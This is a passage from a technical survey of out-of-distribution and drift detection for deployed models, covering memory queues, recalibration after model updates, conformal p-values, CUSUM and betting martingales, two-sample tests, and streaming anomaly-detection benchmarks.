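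2. For each new image, it measures the cosine similarity to the K-th most similar stored crop. A low value means that the image is unfamiliar.
3. It keeps a queue of fixed size with the least familiar images so far. A new image enters the full queue only if it is less familiar than the most familiar one there, which it replaces.
4. The final score is the similarity from step 2 minus the similarity to the fifth most similar image in the queue. A low score indicates an outlier.

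Suppose two images both have a similarity of 0.60 to the training data. If one has a similarity of 0.20 to the queue and the other 0.55, their final scores are 0.40 and 0.05, whereas comparing them with the training data alone would give them the same score.

OODD helped more with distant outliers than with those similar to the training classes. With CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, as the ordinary data, it cut the miss rate of plain nearest-neighbour detection from 53.7% to 24.7% for distant outliers, but only from 61.2% to 57.0% for similar ones. On ImageNet, the miss rate fell from 34.1% to 27.6% for distant outliers and rose from 70.9% to 71.4% for similar ones. A likely reason is that the queue fills with the images that the training comparison ranks as least familiar. If that comparison ranks outliers badly, the queue collects many ordinary images.

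Scores fluctuate in the first few batches unless the queue starts with some outliers. By default, Yang and colleagues use crops of training images on which the classifier has little confidence. Over the whole test, the choice made little difference unless the starting outliers came from the same source as the real ones. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the miss rate for distant outliers was 20.9% with crops, 21.2% with outliers from another source and 21.5% with an empty queue. With a few examples of the real outliers, it was 16.8%. An engineer who has examples of a likely problem can therefore reduce misses by including them in the starting queue.

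A monitor would often run for months without any real outliers, but its queue would still fill with the rarest ordinary inputs and make similar inputs look suspicious. Yang and colleagues saw detection decline when a very large queue accumulated ordinary images. They also tried a stream with 10,000 ordinary images and 100 outliers, where real outliers could make up at most 5% of a full queue at their usual size of 2,048. The AUROC settled within ten batches regardless of the starting outliers, but a stream with no outliers would be a harder test.

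Images leave the queue only when less familiar ones arrive, not because they are old. Yang and colleagues tested the effect by presenting three kinds of outliers in different orders, with CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data:

| Outliers | Miss rate when first | When second | When third | Without OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 35.3% | 42.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| Places | 50.6% | 53.6% | 58.6% | 60.7% |
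| House numbers | 8.1% | 17.8% | 18.7% | 51.8% |

OODD helped wherever a kind of outlier appeared in the stream, but it helped less with later kinds, probably because earlier outliers were still in the queue. The problem may also affect *TTL* (2026), which stores learned text features in a fixed-size bank and keeps those least similar to the known classes. *TINS* (2026) reports that a buffer helps when the kind of outlier changes. In three such streams based on ImageNet, the buffer lowered the average miss rate from 14.0–14.9% to 10.2–10.4%.

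Other methods update the store of ordinary inputs as well. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps one queue for ordinary graphs, such as molecules, and another for suspicious ones. Hou and colleagues report an average AUROC gain of 8.37% over an earlier method on ten pairs of data sets. However, the existing model first divides the graphs into ordinary and suspicious, and they acknowledge that this division can be unreliable near the boundary. Errors there can put graphs in the wrong queue, much as wrongly admitted inputs corrupt MemStream's memory.

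*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) criticises OODD for keeping its reference for ordinary inputs fixed. Fog, for example, can also move pictures of known animals away from the training data. The paper's method, DART, tracks both ordinary and unfamiliar inputs through such changes. This is useful for finding unknown animals in fog, but because DART adapts to the fog, a monitor that should report the fog still needs a comparison with unchanged training data.

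### When the model itself changes

All these designs assume that the same network produced the stored and the new embeddings. Updating the model breaks this assumption even if the inputs stay the same. If the new model's embeddings are the old ones after a random rotation, the distances among the new embeddings are the same as before. But a new embedding of length 1 is about 1.41 from nearly every stored one, so the monitor flags almost every input.

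The simplest remedy is to run the stored inputs through the new model and set the thresholds again. For a reference set of 100,000 texts of 100 tokens each, a model with 100 million parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which take 20 seconds on hardware that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. A model with 100 billion parameters takes about five and a half hours on the same hardware. This remedy only works if the engineer has kept the original inputs, which privacy rules may forbid for medical records or private messages. If the update included training on new data, the fixed set should also include a sample of that data.

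A sliding window eventually refills by itself but causes false alarms until it does. If an ordinary input normally has 5% of the window as neighbours, the window needs about 1,000 inputs from the new model before such an input has 50 neighbours again. Running the old model alongside the new one until then avoids these false alarms.

Search engines face the same problem with far more stored vectors, and some convert embeddings instead of recomputing them. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) learns a transformation from the new embedding space to the old one, using a small sample of items that both models have processed. The method retained 95–99% of the retrieval recall of a full recomputation and added less than 10 microseconds per query. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) concludes that reusing stored vectors in this way only postpones recomputation. The new model can also be trained to stay compatible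 with the old one, but this requires control over its training.

High retrieval recall doesn't guarantee that a converted embedding works for outlier detection, because the transformation is learned from ordinary items and may misplace unusual ones. One of Vejendla's three versions is a pure rotation (with a possible reflection). It preserves every distance among the new embeddings, so it can't move an outlier into the middle of the ordinary inputs unless the two spaces are badly misaligned. Another version, a small neural network, has no such restriction.

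These problems persist for as long as a model keeps learning during deployment. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025), embeddings can change substantially when training alters shared weights, so detectors based on stored features need refitting after each round. The paper predicts fewer difficulties with networks that reserve separate parameters for each task, because their earlier features stay more stable during later training. Giving the monitor its own frozen network would also keep distances comparable, but the monitor would then miss changes that appear only in the deployed model's embeddings.

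## Setting thresholds and raising an alarm about shift

A single flag is weak evidence of a shift, because a monitor also flags some ordinary inputs. An engineer has to set two thresholds, one for the outlier score that flags an input and one for the number of flags that raises an alarm. Labelled outliers are usually unavailable, so both thresholds have to be set using ordinary data.

### Choosing K and a score threshold

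The engineer can choose K first, since K/W is roughly the share of traffic above which a sliding window accepts a new group as normal. The engineer can then compute the K-th neighbour distances of several thousand ordinary inputs and set R at the value that 99% of them stay below, so that the monitor should flag about 1% of ordinary inputs. Rainey and colleagues used such a quantile with K at 1, 10 and 100, and their detectors flagged between 1.0% and 1.7% of new ordinary images. The flag rate for real radar images depended somewhat more on K. As K rose from 1 to 100, it fell from 30% to 25% in one network and from 16% to 9% in another.

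The ordinary inputs used for calibration should be outside both the network's training data and the reference set. A network often places its training examples closer together than new ones, and a point in the reference set can be matched to itself, at distance zero. Either effect makes the threshold too low. Rainey and colleagues set their threshold from the reference set's own distances, which may be why their rates were mostly a little above 1%.

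In the speed comparisons described earlier, Yoon and colleagues and Tran and colleagues chose R so that about 1% of the test data were outliers. This is reasonable for comparing running times but not for detecting drift, because about 1% of the points will be outliers whether or not the stream drifts. A monitor that keeps resetting R to the 99% quantile of its latest scores has the same problem. A monitor has to set its threshold using data from before the period it monitors.

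### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns a score into a rank among calibration scores. If *s* is the score of a new input and *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ are the scores of *n* held-out ordinary inputs, with high scores meaning unusual, then

*p* = (1 + number of *s*ᵢ that are at least *s*) / (*n* + 1).

With 999 calibration scores, of which four are at least as high as the new one, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Flagging every input with *p* ≤ 0.01 gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%, whatever the distribution of the scores, provided that the new input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable. This means that their joint distribution is the same in any order, so the new score is equally likely to take any rank. Old calibration data can break exchangeability on the first day of deployment, as in the mammography trial with thresholds from 2016.

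The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that the true false-positive rate varies from one calibration set to another, following a Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where *n* is the number of calibration scores, α is the target rate, and ℓ is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. For a 1% target, the standard deviation of the true rate is 0.31 percentage points with 999 calibration scores and 0.10 with 9,999. With the smaller set, a monitor could easily flag 1.3% of ordinary inputs.

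### Counting flags in a slide

Suppose that the false-positive rate is exactly 1%, that inputs are independent and that each slide has 500 of them. The monitor then raises 5 false flags per slide on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 2.2. At one million inputs a day there are 2,000 slides, so even a rare count will turn up regularly. The binomial distribution gives these results for three possible limits, where the shift raises the flag rate to 3%:

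| Alarm at | Chance in an ordinary slide | False alarms | Mean delay after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 flags | 0.52% | 10 a day | 610 inputs |
| 15 flags | 0.021% | one every 2.4 days | 930 inputs |
| 17 flags | 0.0017% | one every 29 days | 1,500 inputs |

A common rule sets the limit three standard deviations above the mean, which is 12 flags here. This gives 10 false alarms a day, compared with about three for a bell-shaped distribution, because counts of rare events are skewed towards high values.

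Raising the limit to 17 delays the alarm only slightly for this shift, since 1,500 inputs arrive in about two minutes. The added delay is much longer for a small shift. If the flag rate rises only to 1.5%, a slide has a 0.18% probability of reaching 17 flags, and the mean delay is 279,000 inputs, or almost seven hours.

These figures are very sensitive to calibration. If the true false-positive rate is 1.3%, the limit of 17 causes a false alarm every 1.3 days instead of every 29. With 9,999 calibration scores, an equally unlucky calibration sample would give a rate of 1.1% and a false alarm every nine days.

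Bates and colleagues found a similar problem in Fisher's test, a standard way to combine many p-values into one. When there are three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5% on average, and at least 72% for the worst tenth of calibration sets. They propose larger p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration scores and a share of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, which makes real outliers somewhat harder to detect.

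### When successive inputs depend on each other

Dependence between inputs causes even more false alarms. Suppose a camera trap takes pictures in bursts of ten, and the pictures in a burst are so alike that the monitor flags either all or none of them. A slide contains 50 bursts, each with a 1% chance of being flagged. The mean is still 5 flags, but the standard deviation rises from 2.2 to 7.0. Two flagged bursts produce 20 flags, which is over the limit of 17. At least two bursts are flagged in 8.9% of ordinary slides, or about 180 times a day.

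Such dependence is common in real streams. Gower-Winter and colleagues included a baseline that repeats the previous label. It was right 85% of the time on electricity data and 91% on forest-cover data, while always predicting the most common label so far was right 57% of the time on both. These figures are for labels rather than flags, but inputs that share a label for long stretches are likely to be similar too.

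An engineer can treat each burst as a single input, or set the limit from the flag counts of real slides, kept in their original order to preserve the dependence. The second option needs a lot of history, because a limit that ordinary data should exceed once a month can't be estimated from a week of slides without extrapolation.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A limit on each slide ignores everything in earlier slides, so several slightly high counts in a row never add up to an alarm. CUSUM (cumulative sum), which Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the update rule

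*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ln(*f*₁(*x*ₙ)/*f*₀(*x*ₙ))), starting from *W*₀ = 0,

where *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the probabilities of an observation before and after the change. The alarm comes when *W* reaches a threshold *b*.

Here each observation is whether the monitor flagged an input. If the flag rate rises from 1% to 3%, each flagged input adds ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10, to the total, and each unflagged input adds ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.02. Before the shift, the total falls by 0.009 per input on average and keeps returning to zero. After the shift, it rises by an average of 0.013 per input. This average rise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* between the two distributions, a measure of how easy they are to tell apart.

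The average run length is the mean number of inputs before a false alarm if the distribution doesn't change. For CUSUM it is at least *e*^*b*, so *b* = 17.2 is enough to match the slide limit's 29 million inputs. The delay is roughly *b*/*D*. Xie and colleagues report that no method can achieve a shorter delay in the limit of very rare false alarms. This result applies when inputs are independent and the distributions before and after the change are known.

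The approximation gives these mean delays, in inputs:

| New flag rate | 17 flags per slide | CUSUM tuned to 3% | CUSUM tuned to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,500 | 1,300 | 2,400 |
| 1.5% | 279,000 | very long | 15,700 |

CUSUM hardly improves on the slide limit for the larger shift, but it cuts the delay for the smaller one from almost seven hours to 23 minutes if it is tuned for a small shift. When it is tuned to a flag rate of 3%, its total rises on average only if the actual rate exceeds 1.8%, so it is almost useless at 1.5%. Tuning for the smallest shift that matters is safer, because CUSUM then performs only modestly worse on larger shifts.

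The bound *e*^*b* is conservative, so a lower threshold found by simulation would shorten all the CUSUM delays. Dependence between pictures causes false alarms with CUSUM as easily as with the slide limit. A burst of ten flagged pictures adds 11 to the total, and two bursts close together pass the threshold.

### Betting against exchangeability

CUSUM needs the distributions before and after the change, and *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that in practice these are usually unknown. Conformal test martingales need neither. They treat monitoring as a series of bets that make money on average only if the inputs are not exchangeable. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe the procedure:

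1. Score each new input, for example by its distance to the nearest training point.
2. Rank the score among those of all inputs so far, including the new one, and break ties at random. If the inputs are exchangeable, the resulting p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
3. Start with a capital of 1 and multiply it after each input by *f*(*p*), where *f* is a betting function that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1.
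4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches a threshold *c*.

If the p-values are uniform, every bet is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches *c* is then at most 1/*c*, however long the stream runs. A threshold of 100 therefore gives at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Vovk and colleagues use a betting strategy called the Simple Jumper. It divides the capital among three accounts and multiplies each by *f*(*p*) = 1 + ε(*p* − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. The first account grows when p-values are small, the second stays constant, and the third grows when p-values are large. For example, a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the accounts by 1.48, 1 and 0.52. Before each bet, the program takes 1% of the money in every account and divides it equally among the three. This keeps any account from shrinking to almost nothing,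 so the strategy can switch between betting on small and large p-values. The capital can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 per input, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 inputs.

They tested this on chemical measurements of wine, using 1,000 white wines for training and another 1,000 for calibration before switching to red wines. With the distance to the nearest training wine as the score, the median delay was 29 red wines, the shortest of all the scores they tried. The best score that used labels, the prediction error of a small neural network, had a median delay of 55. A switch from white to red is a large and sudden shift, so this test gives little evidence of how long subtler shifts would take to detect.

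The capital tends to shrink while the distribution stays the same, because the strategy keeps making losing bets. After a long period without a shift, the capital may need many inputs to get back to 1. The conformal version of CUSUM avoids this by comparing the capital with its lowest earlier value and raising an alarm when the ratio reaches *c*. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2024) gives two guarantees for independent, identically distributed inputs. The mean time between false alarms is at least *c* inputs, and in the long run at most one input in *c* triggers a false alarm.

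Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the basic procedure's detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. In one of their examples, the delay is at least about 9% of that time, so a shift after ten million inputs could go unreported for about 900,000 more. For the CUSUM version, the delay can grow with the square root of the average run length.

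Their remedy is to start a new set of bets at every input and combine the results, so that one set begins right at the change and carries no earlier losses. They also average over many betting functions and learn the score from the data. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, or of the average run length, and they prove that this is the best possible rate. In a simulation with a fixed score, restarting made detection up to about 350 times faster than the basic procedure.

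Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also warn that early alarms can be frequent even when the average run length is long, because a few very long runs can pull up the average. Their method limits the chance of a false alarm within *m* inputs to *m* divided by the chosen run length. With a run length of 29 million, the chance of a false alarm on the first day is at most 3.4%.

After a shift, the capital eventually stops growing, because each new input is ranked against more and more inputs of the new kind. Vovk and colleagues call this decay, and it is similar to how a sliding window absorbs a new group. Ranking against a fixed calibration set would prevent decay, but the p-values would share that set's errors and no longer be independent. Exchangeability is also a stricter condition than most engineers care about. Bursts of similar pictures or a cycle of day and night can violate it, so a betting monitor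 may raise an alarm even when nothing unusual has happened.

### Tests on whole windows

A two-sample test compares the distribution of a whole window with that of a reference sample. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference using a similarity function, typically *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/(2σ²)), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average within the window, minus twice the average between the two. It is zero if the distributions are the same.

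A classifier test trains a model to distinguish reference inputs from window inputs and measures its AUROC on inputs held out from training. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the model separates them no better than chance. For either test, the engineer can find a threshold by repeatedly shuffling the two samples together and recomputing the result, which again assumes exchangeable inputs.

Such tests can detect shifts that the outlier monitor misses, as the deer and foxes from earlier show. Suppose the share of deer rises from 50% to 90%, and two pictures have a similarity of 1 if they show the same species and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 0.5 in the reference sample, 0.82 in the window and 0.5 between them, so the squared MMD is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. With 500 pictures in each sample, chance alone produces values of about 0.003. A classifier that can tell deer from foxes would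 reach an AUROC of 0.70. The outlier monitor still flags about 5 pictures per slide, because every picture has plenty of neighbours.

Suppose instead that deer and foxes remain equally common but 10 of the 500 pictures show an animal that the model was not trained on. The squared MMD is 0.0006, well within chance variation, and even a perfect classifier would reach an AUROC of only 0.51. The outlier monitor flags about 15 pictures instead of 5.

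*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) found the same division on seven public data sets with 3 to 64 dimensions. Asadi's own detector first fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, called regimes, to ordinary data. It then flags points by their distance to these clusters instead of their distance to a neighbour. The unexplained mass of a window is the share of its points whose Mahalanobis distance to every regime exceeds a radius τ.

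The usual radius of three standard deviations fails in high dimensions, because an ordinary point in *d* dimensions lies about √*d* standard deviations from the centre of its cluster. With 36 or 64 dimensions, nearly every point is outside the radius, and the AUROC for telling shifted windows from ordinary ones was exactly 0.50. Asadi instead sets the radius τ to the square root of the 99% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with *d* degrees of freedom, which is 4.1 for 6 dimensions and 9.7 for 64. This raised the AUROC to 1.00 on the data with 36 dimensions and 0.89 on the data with 64.

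The comparison used windows of up to 500 points. For the changed proportions, the table covers only the three data sets in which almost all points stayed inside known regimes:

| Change in the window | Unexplained mass | MMD | Classifier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% unusual points, mean AUROC | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 2% unusual points, mean AUROC | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Changed proportions of regimes, range of AUROCs | 0.01–0.47 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.76–1.00 |

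When proportions changed, the unexplained share was lower in almost every shifted window, probably because those windows had more points from the dominant regimes. This gave an AUROC of 0.01. Asadi describes unexplained mass as blind to changed proportions, but a blind detector would have an AUROC near 0.5. An alarm for unusually few flags might catch some of these shifts, but only with large windows, since the count in a slide with 5 expected flags can drop by at most 5.

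The advantage for rare novelties doesn't depend on Asadi's formula. Averaging the mixture model's outlier scores over the window gave the same mean AUROC of 0.86 at 2%. Counting flags from K-th neighbour distances should therefore perform similarly, although Asadi didn't test it. The mixture model has the added benefit of helping to explain each flag, because it identifies the regime nearest to the flagged point and the distance between them.

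The mixture's thresholds became less reliable as the number of dimensions increased. Asadi set them by fitting a curve to the highest training scores, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate. The rate on new data was between 0.96% and 1.14% for up to 16 dimensions, but 1.8% for 36 and 4.1% for 64. At 4.1%, a slide of 500 ordinary inputs would have about 20 flags on average, so ordinary inputs would often exceed the alarm limit of 17. Setting the threshold at a quantile of held-out scores would correct most of this error. For embeddings with 512 numbers, the threshold radius would be 24.3, while a typical ordinary point is 22.6 from its cluster's centre, so small errors in the fitted clusters could push many ordinary points outside. Asadi recommends reducing the dimensions first.

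### LargeMonitor

*LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines whole-batch comparison with CUSUM. It is designed to detect changes in the data stream from which an image classifier keeps learning. A separate, frozen vision network turns each image into an embedding, so the embeddings stay comparable while the classifier learns.

The program computes the similarity *C* between the new batch and a buffer of recent embeddings. It then updates

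*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (μ − *C*ₜ) − κσ),

where μ is the median of recent similarities, σ is their typical deviation from it and κ is 0.5 in the reported tests. An alarm follows when *S* exceeds a chosen multiple of σ. For example, let μ be 0.80, σ be 0.02 and the multiple be 10, so that the threshold is 0.20. If the similarity drops to 0.70, each batch adds 0.10 − 0.01, or 0.09, and the third batch raises the alarm.

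After an alarm, a multimodal language model examines the images farthest from the buffer and names a likely cause, such as a new class, a new style or image corruption, so that the classifier can respond differently to each. The full system helped only slightly on a stream that mixed these causes, raising average accuracy from 80.5% to 82.1% and final accuracy from 82.1% to 82.2%.

Detection worked well at abrupt boundaries between classes, even with the smallest vision network (21 million parameters). When the same objects appeared under gradually changing conditions, only the largest network (6.7 billion parameters) avoided errors. The results also depend on the multiple of σ, although Yuan and colleagues present the detector as needing no threshold tuning for each data set. With the largest network and a multiple of 2, the detector made no errors on two streams but had an error score of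 130 or more on two others. A multiple of 6 kept the score at 5 or below on all four.

The published similarity formula also works only if the batch and the buffer contain the same number of images, but the text describes a much larger buffer. For a deployed model that doesn't retrain, the main drawback is that the buffer holds recent data, so slowly drifting data can enter it and the drift can go undetected.

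### The Window Dilemma

Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that all such alarms are weakly justified, both because the choice of windows shapes the drift an observer perceives and because engineers can rarely verify an alarm. Real streams come without a record of when the distribution changed, so researchers often judge a detector by whether a classifier retrained after each alarm becomes more accurate. Higher accuracy doesn't show that the alarms were right, because retraining on newer data can help at any time, and a detector that raises many alarms causes a lot of retraining.

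Their experiments compare 22 methods on 11 real or partly real streams, including electricity prices, weather, insect sensors and typing patterns. Some methods reset a simple classifier whenever a drift detector raises an alarm. Others ignore drift and retrain a random forest, a large set of decision trees, on a fixed schedule. The median ranks, where 1 is best, were:

| Method | Median rank |
|---|---|
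| Naive Bayes, never reset | 17 |
| Naive Bayes, reset on a schedule | 12 |
| Naive Bayes, reset by a detector | 9–16 |
| Random forest, trained once | 14 |
| Random forest, retrained on recent data | 4 |
| Random forest, retrained on all data so far | 3 |
| Adaptive random forest with drift detectors | 2 |

The adaptive forest had an advantage because it could learn after every input, while the ordinary forests had to wait for their next scheduled update. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore reran it and another online forest with the same wait. One of the two regularly retrained forests was then the most accurate of the four on every stream. Simpler methods still did better on some streams. On electricity prices, a naive Bayes model that learned after every input and was reset by a drift detector reached 86.7% accuracy, against 81.9% for the better of the retrained forests. Gower-Winter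 and colleagues nevertheless conclude that keeping the data and retraining is the best strategy on many of the streams, and they ask what purpose a drift detector then serves.

In the paper's table, the forests beat the simple classifiers largely because they are better classifiers. Among methods using naive Bayes, the best detector had a median rank of 9, ahead of scheduled resets at 12. The same detector was also ahead with another simple classifier, at 9 against 13. These results don't show that detectors are worthless, but frequent resets may explain some of the detector's lead, so the lead doesn't prove that the alarms were correct.

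The experiments also assume that correct labels keep arriving, either after each input or in regular batches. A hospital that waits years for a diagnosis can't retrain its model every 50 patients. It would instead use the monitor to decide when to collect labels early and check whether the model still works.

The choice of windows is less of an obstacle than it appears, both because the training data provide a fixed reference and because Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's method tries every possible starting point while still controlling false alarms. However, their theory covers a single abrupt change between two fixed distributions, not the slow drift in Gower-Winter and colleagues' example.

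The objection about verification is harder to answer. A guarantee on false alarms doesn't require a record of past drift, but it does require exchangeable inputs, which an engineer can't confirm in a live stream. An engineer can measure the delay before an alarm by planting a known shift, such as ten pictures from an unfamiliar camera in a copy of an ordinary slide, but the result applies only to that kind of shift.

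Gower-Winter and colleagues want detectors to show where and how the data changed, as well as when. Counting flags partly does this, because an alarm at 17 flags comes with 17 inputs that someone can inspect and label. About five of them would be ordinary inputs flagged by chance, and the rest may share a visible cause.

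## Accuracy in benchmarks with drifting data

Accuracy benchmarks measure how well a detector's scores separate labelled anomalies from ordinary points, which the speed comparisons described earlier did not measure. Distance-based detectors often do badly in accuracy benchmarks, partly because of how researchers set R and K.

### Detectors that count instead of measuring distances

The main alternatives to distance-based detectors avoid measuring distances between points. Random-tree methods split the data repeatedly at random values of random features. HS-Trees then counts the recent points that fell into the same small region as the new one, and RRCF measures how much the new point changes the tree. Random-projection methods, such as xStream and LODA, turn each point into a few random combinations of its features and count earlier points with similar values. Histogram methods, such as RS-Hash,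 divide a few randomly chosen features into bins and count the points in each.

### Nine detectors on shuffled data

Ntroumpogiannis and colleagues compared nine online detectors on 24 real data sets with 3 to 1,555 features. In most sets, the anomalies are either members of a small class or points that researchers deliberately altered. The team shuffled the data, spread the anomalies evenly over windows of 128 points and tuned each detector for each data set. Shuffling removes any drift, so the results are a baseline for accuracy on a stable stream.

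In the table, as in the paper, an AUROC below 0.6 counts as close to chance. The last column shows how far, on average, each detector fell below the best online detector for each data set.

| Detector | Basis of the score | Data sets close to chance (of 24) | Average AUROC shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| xStream | random projections | 11 | 0.036 |
| MCOD | neighbours and micro-clusters | 11 | 0.079 |
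| HS-Trees | random trees | 13 | 0.079 |
| LODA | random projections | 12 | 0.093 |
| RS-Hash | histograms | 13 | 0.095 |
| RRCF | random trees | 14 | 0.118 |
| LEAP | neighbours | 17 | 0.142 |
| STARE | density in grid cells | 16 | 0.143 |
| CPOD | neighbours | 17 | 0.144 |

xStream was significantly better than RRCF, LEAP, STARE and CPOD by AUROC. MCOD ranked second by average precision, but some of the average precision figures look wrong. For example, the paper lists 0.22 for MCOD on the electricity data, where random scores would get about 0.58 because 57.5% of the points are anomalies. MCOD's AUROC on the same data is 0.62, which is better than random.

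All three neighbour-based methods use the same definition of an outlier, so the gap between MCOD and the other two needs explaining. In a worked example in the paper, CPOD flags a point that MCOD accepts, but only because the example breaks CPOD's rules by leaving some points without a core point within R.

The differences come from the scores and settings. Calculating AUROC requires a ranking, so the team replaced the yes-or-no answers with scores. For LEAP and CPOD, the score was one divided by the number of neighbours found. MCOD's score also depended on the distance to the nearest micro-cluster. LEAP and CPOD stop searching at about K neighbours, so many inliers get nearly the same score.

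The radius, R, may have been a bigger problem. The team did not rescale the data, yet every tuned R was below 4. On the forest-cover data, LEAP used R = 3.4, whereas Tran and colleagues used 525 on their version of the same data. At 3.4, probably no point had any neighbours, so all points got the same score. LEAP's AUROC was 0.5 on this and six other data sets, the value that tied scores produce.

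The K-th neighbour distance, which needs no radius, did much better. When the team added six offline detectors, which compare each point with the whole data set, the K-th neighbour distance and LOF were both among the top three of all 16. On two sets of speech data with 617 features, their AUROCs were between 0.71 and 0.82, while MCOD, LEAP and CPOD scored between 0.48 and 0.50. Neighbour distances can therefore be useful even with hundreds of dimensions. MCOD, LEAP and CPOD may have scored lower because a window of 128 points was too small, although the choice of radius could also explain the difference.

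Offline detectors were also unreliable. On half of the data sets, more than half of the 16 detectors performed close to chance. Deliberately altered points were harder to find than members of a small class. On average, 11.3 detectors failed on data sets with altered points, compared with 7.6 on those with small classes.

### Anomalies in a few features, and anomalies that last

Ntroumpogiannis and colleagues also used synthetic data with 20 to 100 features, in which each anomaly is unusual in only two to five features. Random scores would have an average precision of about 0.02 on these data, and the best online detector reached only 0.16. MCOD was up to ten times as accurate as the tree methods with 20 and 40 features but lost this advantage with 80 and 100, where random projections did best.

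Extra features hide such anomalies, as a short calculation shows. Suppose each feature normally adds 1 to the squared distance between two points, but an anomaly's two unusual features add 5 each. With 20 features, the anomaly's distance to other points is √28 instead of √20, an increase of 18%. With 100 features, it is √108 instead of √100, an increase of only 4%.

Another test used five recordings of computer systems with long-lasting faults, such as an overloaded processor. MCOD, CPOD, LEAP, STARE, LODA and xStream all had an AUROC of 0.5 on every recording. A version of HS-Trees that gradually forgets old data had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.98. The team attributes this to long faults filling the window and starting to look normal, as a new camera's pictures do. That probably happened, but the identical AUROC of 0.5 for six different detectors suggests that tied outlier scores also contributed.

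### StrAD: training once or updating

*In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors that keep updating do better on real streams than detectors trained once. Its benchmark, StrAD, uses 200 time series from 17 data sets, including heart recordings, server measurements and industrial sensors. The researchers tuned the updating methods on 20 series and used the other 180 for evaluation.

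Each series starts with a training segment, which may contain anomalies. Nineteen methods, including nearest-neighbour search, LOF, isolation forests and several neural networks, learned from this segment and then stayed fixed. Ten others kept updating, including MCOD, LEAP, MemStream, SDOstream and SWKNN, which scores each point by its K-th neighbour distance in a sliding window.

The methods trained once were clearly more accurate on average. To check whether they merely benefited from long training segments, Parrino and colleagues shortened the segments for 142 series from 15 of the data sets:

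| Training data used | Average precision, trained once | Average precision, updating | Relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.281 | 0.171 | 64% |
| 75% | 0.274 | 0.185 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.270 | 0.184 | 47% |

Slightly more than half of the narrowing comes from the updating methods, which improved with less initial data. The methods trained once lost only 4% of their average precision when the training data was halved.

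These averages depend on which methods the benchmark includes, but the individual rankings show the same pattern. SWKNN was the only updating method in the top half, and seven of the bottom ten were updating methods. The best method overall, significantly better than SWKNN, was a convolutional neural network (CNN) that predicts the next values and uses its prediction error as the outlier score. The CNN processed about 770 points per second, which is fast enough for many uses.

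On series with only single-point anomalies, by contrast, the four best methods of each kind did not differ significantly. They may still not be equally good, because a smaller set of series makes real differences harder to detect.

### How StrAD identified drift

Parrino and colleagues identified the drifting series in four steps:

1. Divide each series into consecutive batches as long as its training segment.
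2. For each channel, such as one sensor, make a histogram of the values in each batch and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between every pair of batches.
3. For each pair of batches, keep the largest divergence over all channels.
4. Rank the series by their largest remaining divergence and select the top 75.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions *P* and *Q* with their average, *A* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

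JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*A*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*A*).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, computed with base-2 logarithms, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the share of deer in the camera-trap pictures rises from 50% to 90%, the divergence between the two sets of labels is about 0.15. Every selected series has a divergence of at least 0.65 somewhere, so the subset contains only series with large changes. In a synthetic check, a fourfold increase in random noise produced a divergence of only about 0.3. Parrino and colleagues consider it a success that their procedure ignores this increase, but a monitor for distribution shift should report it.

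The procedure also tests one channel at a time, so it misses changes in how channels vary together. It selects a series if even one channel changes, so many selected series are mostly stable. In the server data, about 13% of the channels drift on average, and in the credit-card data only one of 29 does. Drift in so few channels may have little effect on a distance computed over all of them.

### What drift did to accuracy

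Methods that update generally lost less accuracy on the drifting series. Seven of the ten lost less accuracy than about 70% of the methods trained once did. When Parrino and colleagues compared the four best methods of each kind, they found almost no gap for abrupt, periodic and irregular drift. Under continuous drift, the methods trained once kept a lead about half as large as on stable series, probably because some of them recognise the shape of a pattern even after its level has changed, according to the paper. The most accurate methods on the drifting series were still mostly ones trained once.

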